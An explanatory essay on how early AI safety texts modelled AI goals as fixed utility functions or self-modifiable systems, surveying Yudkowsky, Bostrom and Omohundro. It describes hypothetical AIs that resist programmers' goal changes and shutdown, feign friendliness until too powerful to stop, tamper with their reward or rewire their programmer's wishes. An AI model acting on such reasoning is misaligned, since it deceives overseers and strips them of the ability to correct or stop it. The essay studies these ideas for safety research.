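# Fixed utility functions and self-modifiable goal systems as models in early AI safety arguments

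## What it means for an AI's goals to be fixed or changeable

Much of the early theory in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how its makers could prevent this, depends on assumptions about what an AI's goals are. In the most common model, an AI scores possible futures by a numerical rule its makers wrote and takes whichever action scores best. In a rival model, an AI's goals may change as it learns, reasons or edits its own code. The difference matters most for a system that improves itself, because once it has rewritten large parts of itself several times, predicting its behaviour requires knowing whether it still has its original goals.

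### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome, or each whole history of events, a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A utility maximiser is an agent (any system that chooses actions in response to what it observes) that picks the action with the highest expected utility. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, reduced the machinery to four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function over the outcomes, and the probability of each outcome given each action. For every action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

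EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The field's standard example is a paperclip maker. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. A much simpler machine is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose its utility function counts the paperclips it has made by the end of the year, and it has two plans to choose from.

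| Plan | Possible results | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start production at once | 90% chance of 1,000 paperclips, 10% chance of none | 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 |
| Rewrite its own planning software, then start production | 50% chance of 2,000 paperclips, 50% chance of 200 | 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 200 = 1,100 |

The maximiser rewrites its software, even though half the time this leaves it with only 200 paperclips. Expected utility is an average over many imagined repetitions, and neither plan can actually produce 1,100 paperclips.

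A utility function can assign values to situations as well as count objects. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot police officer that sees a hitman aiming at a victim. He assigns nine outcomes values between 0 (both dead) and 1 (neither shot), giving most of the weight to the victim's safety. With the probabilities he chooses, shooting at the hitman has an expected utility of 0.764 and holding fire has 0.36, so the robot shoots.

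The formula rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 and that Hibbard restates. The theorem sets four conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not be circular. If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as the first. Mixing the same extra gamble into both sides of a comparison, in equal proportion, must not change the order. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the gambles in the same way.

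The theorem shows that a utility function can describe such an agent, but not that the agent contains one. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a forum post from the research group QURI, calls a utility function "operational" if it is a program that does the optimising, and "descriptive" if it is an observer's guess, which may fit only a pattern of behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) notes that, in the ordinary setting without self-modification, any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the agent would have taken anyway. Saying that an AI "has a utility function" therefore tells us very little about it. The fixed-goal picture requires the stronger claim that the AI's program contains a particular utility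 function and uses it to choose actions.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and self-modification

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Older texts call final goals "terminal goals" or "supergoals" and instrumental ones "subgoals". The paperclip maker's final goal is paperclips. Better planning software is an instrumental goal, which the machine values only as long as it expects the software to lead to more paperclips. If the machine learns that rewriting its planning software succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the expected utility of rewriting falls to 740. The machine then drops the goal of better software and starts production at once, but its utility function has not changed.

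An agent's subgoals can change with its beliefs while its final goals stay the same. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, but he would still want to save her life. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, likewise expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns. So a change in what an AI does, or even in what it appears to be aiming at, is weak evidence that its final goals have changed. People find it hard to tell subgoals from final goals even in their own case. Someone may treat lower crime as an end in itself until they realize, during an argument about gun control, that they valued it for the sake of human lives.

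An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), policy or goals. The resulting agent is called a successor, as is any new agent that the original builds. Everitt and colleagues observe that any agent that is physically part of the world it acts on can, in principle, modify itself. A humanoid robot could plug itself into a terminal and patch its code. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has also modified itself.

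In their formal model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of what the agent will be at the next step. In one version, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, and its policy changes as a result. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses the policy or utility function it already has. Under this definition, learning from experience does not by itself count as modifying the policy. A program that uses Q-learning, a standard method for improving estimates of how good each action is, behaves differently after a thousand games than after ten, but it has followed the same rule throughout, and that rule specified how to respond to its games.

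### The two models side by side

A hard-coded goal is one that the system's makers write in and that its own learning or reasoning does not revise. A goal system is everything in an agent that determines what it pursues, including any rules for revising its goals. It is self-modifiable if the agent's own operation can change its final goals. Usage varies, and Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) uses "goal system" for a future architecture built around a utility function over states of affairs. This already assumes much of the maximiser model.

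| | Maximiser with a hard-coded goal | Self-modifiable goal system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal sits | In an explicit utility function, apart from beliefs and planning | In editable values, learned dispositions or competing drives, together with the rules for revising them |
| What can change it | Its makers, outside tampering, a hardware fault, a botched edit | All of these, and also the agent's own experience, reasoning and deliberate edits |
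| What self-improvement touches | Speed, memory, knowledge and planning, with the goal as the standard for judging each change | The same parts, and possibly the goals and the standard too |

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom describes the maximiser's architecture as a "definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal" and recommends that people build superintelligence that way. He contrasts it with human beings, whose evolved drives, plans and ideals compete and shift with circumstances, so that a person may have no top goal. For a maximiser, improvement means getting better at pursuing a goal that is already settled. Muehlhauser and Helm see no reason to expect that a very capable paperclip maker will eventually decide it has made enough and take up another aim.

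Designers may deliberately make an AI's goals changeable. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers an agent that updates its values while it carries out tasks. The agent must start with some values, because without motivation it would do nothing, not even learn. These initial values influence what it does while its values are open to revision, so the revision is not neutral. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* suggests that learning systems have a whole distribution of values, which depends on the situation and shifts as new situations arise. On that view, the goals would not be in a single line of code that an engineer could inspect or lock.

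Goals can also become changeable by accident. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that makers may encode a goal only implicitly, in a complicated algorithm. An edit meant to speed up the algorithm could then change the goal unintentionally. Gradual change in final goals that neither the agent nor its makers chose is usually called value drift. Knowingly choosing to gain a new final value is not drift. Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the example of a person who decides to have a child, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not care much for children now.

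### Three meanings of "fixed"

Calling the paperclip maker's goal fixed could mean that the machine is unable to rewrite it. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, this is the case where only one utility function is available, which makes the agent a standard one that cannot modify itself. In practice, the inability might come from an operating system that denies the program access to its own machine code. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would stop a capable system from improving itself, since it could build a proxy agent to do the forbidden computation, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and edit that. He is discussing barriers to self-improvement in general, but the same workarounds could be used to change a goal. A goal is fixed in this sense only if every way of changing it is blocked, including those its makers overlooked.

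A fixed goal could also mean one that the machine is able to rewrite but does not want to. In this literature, saying that an agent "wants" something means only that its decision procedure ranks actions that bring it about above actions that do not. Such an agent could choose a different utility function but keeps choosing the one it already has. Everitt and colleagues regard this as a more robust aim for designers than making the goal impossible to rewrite, because it would be hard to keep a highly intelligent agent from discovering ways to modify itself. Goal preservation goes further and means an agent's own effort to keep its final goals from being changed, whether by itself or by others. One example is Bostrom's superintelligence, which would resist any attempt to turn it away from making paperclips. An agent could in principle decline to change its own goals without resisting its makers'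 attempts to change them.

"Fixed" may also mean only that the designers chose the goal's starting value. Everitt and colleagues describe a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its designer sets the initial utility function to reward legal moves and wins. A bug lets the agent submit, in place of a move, a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1, so its score no longer depends on the game. The designer's specification lasts only until the agent uses the bug. Whether an agent would use it depends on whether it evaluates the future by its current utility function or by the one it would have afterwards.

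The distinction between these meanings matters because programming a goal into a system establishes only what the goal is when the system starts. A claim that the goal will stay the same needs further support, either from limits on what the system can modify or from an account of how it chooses among changes to itself.

### Full access to one's own code, with a stable goal

Goal stability means that a system keeps the same final goals as it modifies itself. A system can have stable goals even if it can change its own code, as the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, illustrates. Schmidhuber (2005) writes that the machine's initial learning algorithm is not hardwired and that the machine can rewrite itself completely. But it performs a rewrite only after a built-in proof searcher, which it can also replace, has proved the rewrite useful according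 to a formal utility function that reflects expected reward and computation time. In an explanation for Serious Science, Schmidhuber adds that the first self-change must be provably useful by the present utility function, taking into account the effects of later self-changes.

The Gödel machine fits both columns of the table. It can rewrite all of its own code, as in the self-modifiable model, but it uses an explicit utility function to evaluate every change, as in the maximiser model, including any change to the utility function itself. Knowing how much of itself a system can rewrite is therefore not enough to predict what it will go on pursuing.

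An AI's goals could also start out changeable and become fixed. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant says Yudkowsky expects an AI's goals to be unstable at first and to become more stable as training or self-modification proceeds. In a passage quoted there, Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser would emerge from a messy training process, not from a paperclip factory. In his account, the original training criterion turns into a fixed utility function that nobody wrote down.

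### A stable goal and a good goal

A goal can be stable whether or not it is good. Bostrom's 2003 paper applies the same reasoning to good and bad goals. He argues that a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal will stay friendly, or at least will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. This reasoning does not depend on what the goal is, so if it works, it applies equally well to the paperclip goal.

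The typical worry about a maximiser with a hard-coded goal is that the goal will be bad and will never change. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with a "Golem Genie", an all-powerful being that takes one moral theory from its human questioner and enforces it literally until the end of time. If the questioner names hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure matters, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the same pleasurable experience.

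The typical worry about a self-modifiable goal system is that it will lose a good goal. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. But if goals can change, people might also be able to correct a bad one. This would require corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown by one's makers. A system whose goal merely drifts is not corrigible, because the goal can drift in any direction, regardless of what the makers want.

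*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) includes two kinds of AI design among its routes to disaster. The first is a self-modifying design, such as directed evolution, that keeps no constant target. The second keeps its target perfectly, but its builders did not understand the target they chose. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that a solar system tiled with tiny smiley faces would satisfy. Yudkowsky thought at the time that keeping a well-specified "abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system" was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was designing an invariant that would not automatically wipe out the human species.

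## What the early Friendly AI and Less Wrong texts assumed

People often say that early AI safety writing assumed a simple maximiser with a hard-coded goal. If it did, its warnings apply much less to AI built in other ways. Yudkowsky's writing from 2001 to 2008 is a good place to check, since he produced much of the early theory of "Friendly AI", his name for an AI that benefits people and continues to do so as it becomes more capable. He wrote it at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

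Simple maximisers appear repeatedly in these texts. It matters whether Yudkowsky expected someone to build one, used it to show how a design would fail, or recommended it.

### Why an AI that is certain of its goals resists correction

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that has three final goals, G1, G2 and G3, and treats them as correct by definition. Its programmers decide to remove G3. The AI predicts what will happen if it stops them and if it lets them go ahead.

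| | The AI stops the programmers | The AI lets them remove G3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of the future AI | G1, G2, G3 | G1, G2 |
| What the future AI works to bring about | G1, G2, G3 | G1, G2 |
| Score by the AI's present goals | 3 out of 3 | 2 out of 3 |

So the AI stops them, and would do so even if G3 were trivial or harmful. It needs no fear of change or instinct for self-defence, because it scores both futures by the goals it has today. After the removal, the future AI might achieve everything it wanted, but the present AI gives that no weight.

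A footnote allows an exception. Suppose an AI's goal is growth, and someone threatens to destroy it unless it changes its goals. Changing them may then serve its present goals better than refusing would, though cheating would be better still if the AI thought it could get away with it.

Subgoals do not cause the same trouble, because an AI drops them when it learns that they don't serve its final goals. An AI that expects a subgoal S1 to lead to G1 can endorse in advance the rule "drop S1 if evidence turns up against it", because it expects such evidence mainly in cases where S1 is useless. It would not endorse dropping S1 for no reason. Yudkowsky's remedy is to make final goals open to evidence in the same way.

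### Goals as hypotheses about an ideal

He calls the remedy "external reference semantics". The AI treats its present final goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, "Friendliness", and treats what its programmers tell it as evidence, because they know more about Friendliness than it does. If they want to remove G3, the AI learns that G3 was probably never part of Friendliness, so it no longer sees a future without G3 as lacking one of its goals.

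The AI is willing to listen to its programmers because its description of Friendliness might be wrong. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting that description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right. The plan then has an 81 per cent chance of achieving Friendliness. The doubt about the description usually doesn't affect which plan the AI chooses, because it lowers every plan's score alike. It does matter when a plan would cut the AI off from its programmers, because an AI that can no longer learn about Friendliness is less likely to achieve it in the 10 per cent of cases where the description is wrong.

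Yudkowsky also gives a version that a less sophisticated AI could follow. Friendliness might be X or Y. The AI has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks its programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't, so asking is better whichever answer is true. The AI therefore has a reason to ask without a separate goal of obeying programmers.

One calculation shows how much weight a programmer's word would carry with the AI. The AI is 90 per cent confident that some action is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and sorts them by whether the action is Friendly and what the programmer says.

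| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds where the action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Worlds where it is not | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Resulting probability that it is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

In this example, one objection from a programmer is enough to overturn a confident belief. Silence counts as mild approval because the programmers are more likely to speak up about a bad action than a good one. Yudkowsky describes this as an unintended consequence.

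All this depends on the AI believing that its programmers understand Friendliness and report it honestly, and the programmers themselves teach it that belief. Yudkowsky accepts the circularity but sees that it limits how far the AI can trust them. If the AI reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers are badly deluded about everything, no assurance from them can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent, unless it finds other grounds for trusting them. A deliberate lie could do much more damage, because an AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic would have reason to doubt everything else they had given it, including its source code.

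An AI with goals of this kind would also extend them beyond its instructions. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each should travel at 40 miles per hour. The AI can guess the instruction for vehicle 4,145 before they give it. If it assigns a 10 per cent chance to its goal being consistent over time and a 10 per cent chance to hearing "40" again, it has a 1 per cent hypothesis that this vehicle should also travel at 40. If no other consideration weighs against moving the vehicle, that 1 per cent is enough for the AI to set it moving.

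One could say that such an AI has a fixed final goal, Friendliness, and that only its beliefs about Friendliness change. One could also say that its final goals change, because the description that guides its choices changes. Either interpretation fits the design, but neither fits the usual picture of a hard-coded goal, in which the programmers' first attempt at writing the goal down is final.

### Why probabilities are not enough

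Yudkowsky warns that it is unsafe to seek the same result only by attaching a probability to each goal and letting events raise or lower it. Such a system is mathematically the same as one that has several goals of different strengths, with certain events changing the strengths. He writes, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." Unless the designers are very careful, the AI will pursue whichever signals adjust the numbers, and those signals will be its new goals, as unquestionable as the old ones.

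How an AI treats changes to its goal depends on how it represents that goal. An AI that tries to achieve "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains" can succeed by replacing the contents with something easy. This is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its measure of success instead of succeeding. An AI that tries to achieve a particular description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes, has no reason to do that, because a future in which it pursued something else would score badly by that description. But for the same reason it will resist its programmers' improvements, and Yudkowsky calls it "too stable". If the AI instead aims at the external thing that its description only approximates, it has reason to reject arbitrary edits and accept informed ones.

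He illustrates the progression with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI takes this to mean it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

| Design | What the AI does when the programmer protests | What the change fixes, and what is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is correct by definition | Refuses to revise its goals, because revision would make the copies less likely | Nothing fixed yet |
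| A "meta-supergoal" sits above the goal | Accepts the correction, infers that its real goal is the programmer's satisfaction, and sets off to rewire his brain | It no longer clings to the copies, but approval has become the target |
| The AI sees its own code as the result of what a sane programmer was trying to achieve | Agrees to revise its goals, having already transformed the Midwest | It wants the right kind of correction, but it acted before checking |
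| As before, with better external reference semantics, ethical rules and training on difficult scenarios | Reasons that a ten-second delay costs little compared with a mistake, and asks before doing anything | The AI's first guess is as bad as ever, but it does no harm |

The AI in the top row is the simple maximiser of the common account, and the other designs try to repair its failure. The meta-supergoal makes the AI's original goal revisable by placing another goal above it, but that higher goal is itself beyond question, so the same problem recurs one level up. Even the successful AI has not understood the instruction. It is safe because it doubts itself and has learned that its programmer is "touchy" about this sort of error.

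The dialogues are fiction, and nobody had built any of the four systems. In 2003 Bill Hibbard, who wrote the robot police officer example, complained that *Creating Friendly AI* left its key terms undefined. Yudkowsky (2003) replied that the work was "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI's senses can supply, and computations the AI knows how to perform.

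### Drift, growth and accident in the early debate

If an AI's goals can improve, they could also get worse, so something has to guide how they change. *Creating Friendly AI* proposes convergence. An ordinary goal system can recover from mistaken subgoals by learning more about the world. An AI that rewrites itself can also recover from badly written code, as long as the errors don't affect its beliefs about its own function. Yudkowsky wanted a system that could also recover from errors in its final goals and in the philosophy behind them. Ideally, any competent team that set out to build a Friendly AI would end up with the same one, whatever mistakes it had made at the start. He thought this probably wouldn't happen by itself, because the AI would need some correct content to begin with.

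Yudkowsky also planned for accidental changes to an AI's goals. If a fault gave a mature AI new goals, he expected it to realize that its programmers would oppose it, and to feign Friendliness until it was too powerful to stop. One safeguard was a "flight recorder", which combined deterministic hardware with a complete log of inputs. Investigators could use it to reconstruct any past state of the AI and look for the moment when it decided to hide its intentions. Checking the AI's entire history would take as much computing as the AI had used since it began, and he thought only very rich projects could afford it.

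The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could settle such questions in advance. Writing to the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, he argued that predicting the stability of a complex system from first principles is very hard and that intuitions about it are usually wrong. He thought the real study of goal systems would probably have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky (2002) objected to the comparison with systems like the weather. He answered that if someone looks at a finished Friendly AI and sees only a self-modifying goal system following a complex dynamic, the AI has been built badly. They should see "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself". This is a fair description of his aim, but it doesn't answer Goertzel's point, because knowing that an AI is trying to improve its goals doesn't let anyone predict where its efforts will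 lead.

In his reply to Hibbard a year later, Yudkowsky argued just as firmly that the goals should not stay as the makers wrote them. He wrote that a Friendly AI needs the capacity for moral growth, "not a morality frozen in time". He reasoned that people of today will probably look barbaric to later generations, as people of the early twentieth century do now, so no civilization should impose its views on the next billion years.

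### An AI that asks what should replace it

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky recalls starting from the problem that an expected utility maximiser with a constant utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". He thought he therefore needed a way to make the function correctable and to keep it correctable while the AI modified itself.

The new proposal was to take the AI's goals from improved versions of people's wishes. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would want box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition". An AI would estimate humankind's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. If they were too chaotic to determine,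 a young AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

The program that does the estimating is only an "initial dynamic". Its main task is to find out what program humankind would want to run next. The answer might be a better version of the same program, a different sort of AI, a constitution, or nothing at all, in which case the system would switch itself off. The programmers therefore "do not need to get the dynamic exactly right the first time", though Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones.

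This makes the "invariant" he describes in the same paper easy to misread. Something has to persist through self-modification, or the AI could change in any direction. The invariant is a link between successive versions, where each version chooses the next by a standard that traces back to what people would want. It is not a list of values, and it need not be the initial dynamic, which may replace itself entirely.

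In the paper, Yudkowsky is scornful of giving an AI a list of values. If human motivation consisted of 245 separate drives and programmers copied rough versions of ten into an AI, it would get those ten slightly wrong and ignore the other 235. Treating motivation as a sum of drives is itself a simplification, and he adds that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions".

### The case against simple goals

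Most readers met these ideas through the Sequences, a long series of essays that Yudkowsky began on the blog Overcoming Bias and that is now on the forum LessWrong. *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) criticizes people who think they have found the one simple utility function that would make a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky takes some of the blame because he had used the word "supergoal" for whatever a system steers towards. He meant "super" only in the sense of the parent in a diagram of goals, but some readers had gone looking for the supreme goal from which all ethics follows.

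One proposal was that an AI should maximise complexity. When asked why such an AI would care whether mothers love their children, supporters replied that family relationships are complex. Yudkowsky points out that an AI maximising complexity would also consider whether anything was more complex than a family. Human beings have many values that do not derive from one another, and a utility function can have as many terms as it needs. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, he complained that the groundwork for this single point had taken more than a month of other posts.

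One commenter objected that adding terms did not solve the deeper problem. An agent that maximises a utility function will never knowingly change it, however complicated the function is, and is therefore "motivationally frozen". This was essentially the problem of G3. Yudkowsky asked his readers to postpone the general discussion. He told another reader that a complex utility function would be enough as far as the argument had gone, but that there were reasons, which he did not go into, not to use a standard one in a Friendly AI. Someone who read only the post would have learned that simple utility functions fail, and could reasonably have concluded that the plan was to write a very complicated one.

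The best-known story in the series, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), has no AI in it. The reader's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the reader has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The reader sets it to favour outcomes in which the mother is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the sky. To prevent regrettable outcomes, the device avoids any future in which the reader presses a certain button, but a falling beam kills the reader before they can press it. If the reader had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality, because nobody can tell in advance which values will matter.

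The Outcome Pump is a pure case of a fixed goal because it cannot learn, reason or rewrite itself. It shows how much a goal specification would have to contain, but not what happens to the specification in a mind that changes.

A superintelligence would very likely know what people had meant, as critics of such stories often reply, but knowing what people want is different from wanting it. An AI could predict that its makers would be horrified by its plans and carry on, because its goal does not take their horror into account. Telling it to "do what we mean" does not solve this, because somebody must first turn that instruction into code. A superintelligence could perhaps write the code correctly, but its makers need the code earlier, for the much less capable system that grows into the superintelligence. If that first system has no reason to adopt its makers' real intentions, becoming more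 intelligent will not give it one.

The argument is sound for an AI whose learning improves its understanding of the world without changing its goals. If learning also shapes the AI's goals, its designers' initial specification determines less of what it ends up pursuing, and whether better understanding would lead to better goals depends on how the system learns.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) returns to the AI that rewired its programmer's brain. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the goal "Do what I want". It gets 20 points if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 points if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. It gets nothing if the programmer wants one and the world contains the other. If X is hard to obtain and Y is something like iron atoms, the AI does best by altering the programmer to want iron. Capping the score does not help,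 because the AI will still prefer a programmer whose wishes it can satisfy with near certainty. The designers also cannot forbid all changes to the programmer, because even talking to someone changes them.

Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, one calculates the sum. The other calculates the answer to "What will this calculator display?", so any answer it gives is correct. An AI meant to satisfy whatever its programmer ends up wanting resembles the second calculator. He argues that people asking what is right resemble the first, except that they cannot read their own question, which is enormously long.

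Despite its title, Yudkowsky's post "Morality as Fixed Computation" does not treat values themselves as fixed. He says that moral arguments can change people's final values and even their idea of what a moral argument is, but that all such changes grow out of one starting question. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose summary of Yudkowsky's view had prompted the post, asked where that question comes from, and whether someone whose preferences change later in life meant something different by "should" before the change or was mistaken at one of the two times. An AI designer would need to know which is true to tell moral growth from value drift.

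### The forecast of drift followed by a freeze

Yudkowsky stated his predictions most plainly in December 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he listed his positions, explicitly without justifying them. He expected that an AI able to improve itself would become far more capable in days to a couple of years. He described two ways this could go.

In the default scenario he described, researchers with a shallow understanding build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, making changes that help on balance but "may introduce value drift". Eventually it is clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its goals, "at which point its values freeze (forever)". In the outcome he hoped for, the builders understand what they are doing, and the AI never makes a change that might alter its values. Their techniques must preserve this guarantee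 through a billion successive modifications. Even a one-in-a-million chance of altering a goal each time would be too high, because it would lead to about a thousand alterations. The guarantee covers only the internal criterion by which the AI chooses actions, not the effects of those actions in the world.

In the default case, the AI starts as a self-modifiable goal system and becomes a maximiser with a fixed goal. By the time its goals become fixed, they only partly reflect what its makers chose, and the AI keeps whatever goals it has at that point. This forecast assumes that a capable agent will want to keep its current goals, which Omohundro argued in a paper of the same year, and that it will find a reliable way to do so. Yudkowsky supports neither assumption in the post.

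The desired AI is less rigid than the guarantee of a billion safe modifications suggests. Its makers have it work out which values humankind would settle on after reflection, rather than giving it "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas". It then produces new code that overwrites its own. The guarantee is meant to protect this process from accidental change, but the process may result in a very large, deliberate change to the AI.

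Hanson was not persuaded that this removed the makers' own values. He replied that wanting an AI to carry out the result of a process that considers everyone's wishes is still a want, and the makers still choose it. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all, even if both are doing what they prefer. Yudkowsky may be right about fairness, but Hanson's observation holds for the architecture, because every one of these designs starts, at some level, from something its programmers wrote.

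### How later readers merged the different uses

The simple maximiser has a different job in different texts, and so does the idea of a fixed goal.

| Text | How a fixed-goal system appears | What Yudkowsky favours instead |
|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | Illustration of failure: the defence of G3 and the copies of the programmer | Goals as hypotheses that the AI can correct |
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) | Illustration of failure: a short list of principles that nobody can revise | A starting program that can replace itself |
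| *Fake Utility Functions* and *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) | Illustration of failure: goals that leave out most of what people value | No design offered |
| *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) | Illustration of failure: an AI that changes people's wishes to suit itself | A fixed question whose answers can change |
| *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) | Forecast: values that drift and then freeze | Guaranteed self-modification, with values taken from human reflection |

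None of these texts recommends the simple maximiser. Bostrom came closest among the early authors when he advised giving a superintelligence a single top goal. So the common account has some basis in the early literature, but it gets Yudkowsky's designs wrong. It is more accurate about his reasoning, since he used expected utility even when he was looking for a way around its consequences, and he thought a sufficiently advanced AI would eventually hold its values steady.

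Later discussion often concerned the narrower question of how to state human values precisely enough for a machine to optimise them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) recalls that people at MIRI emphasised a "value identification problem", that of picking out valuable outcomes for an advanced agent, and he cites a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky. Barnett restates the problem as specifying a utility function that closely reflects human values. He asks whether GPT-4, a language model that seemed to follow instructions and respect moral limits fairly well, showed that the problem was easier than MIRI had thought. He says he is not accusing MIRI of believing that AIs would fail to understand human values.

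Less careful readers cited *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* as proof of that belief, and in May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to complain about this. He wrote that the story was about how much information human values contain, and that it bore on what an AI would have to want, not on what it could predict or understand. He also pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI.

The confusion is understandable because the Sequences explain at length why a simple utility function would be disastrous but say very little about how to build a goal system that accepts correction, which Yudkowsky had left to longer and more technical documents. The device that obeys a bad wish to the letter is also much easier to remember than an AI that assigns a probability to its own idea of Friendliness. Readers who mistook this illustration for the design would conclude that Friendly AI meant writing the perfect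 wish. If they also mistook it for the forecast, they would think the danger came from machines too literal-minded to understand people. The 2008 forecast was actually of a machine whose values had changed during self-improvement, before it became able to protect them.

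## The argument that a self-modifying agent will keep its goals

Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI's values would drift and then freeze depends on the AI wanting to keep whatever values it has when the drift ends. According to the usual argument for this, an agent that can rewrite its goals, and has no rule against doing so, will nearly always choose to keep them.

### The argument and its premises

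1. The agent can choose among changes to itself, and some of these changes would alter its final goals.
2. Before making a change, the agent predicts what its successor would do and what would happen as a result.
3. It ranks these results by the final goals it has now.
4. A successor with different final goals would usually do less for the present goals than a successor that kept them.
5. The agent will therefore usually reject changes to its final goals.

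Steve Omohundro's standard example, which he presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008, is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He expects it to resist being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends the example to changes in the robot's goal. The robot would resist having its utility function altered to include checkers, because it would then play less chess.

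Suppose the robot expects to win 9,000 games of chess over its lifetime. With the altered function, it would divide its time between chess and checkers, winning 4,500 games of chess and, because checkers games are shorter, 13,500 of checkers. The altered function would score that future at 18,000, but the robot decides by its present function, which scores it at 4,500.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with an example in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would then kill, and he doesn't want people to die. Being told that he would be content afterwards wouldn't change his mind. The example is persuasive partly because most readers share Gandhi's goal and think he is morally right to refuse. The argument can't depend on this agreement, since it also applies to a robot that cares only about chess.

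In a 2012 paper, Bostrom treats the point as a case of "instrumental convergence", the thesis that some instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His examples include survival, acquiring resources, and "goal-content integrity", his term for keeping one's final goals unaltered. An agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to achieve them. He thinks goal-content integrity matters more than survival for software agents. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine may not need any particular copy to last, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Programs might exchange memories and skills so freely that an observer could keep track of them only by their goals.

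In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls such tendencies "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and might resist. He remarks that filing a tax return serves most people's goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. His comparison fits the argument better than the word "drive" does, because the argument describes the result of a calculation. If the circumstances change enough, the same calculation will favour changing the goal.

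### From implicit goals to an explicit utility function

Omohundro applies the argument to nearly every sufficiently powerful AI, including neural networks and other systems in which nobody has written down a goal. He must therefore first show that a system whose goals are implicit in its code would come to have a definite utility function worth protecting.

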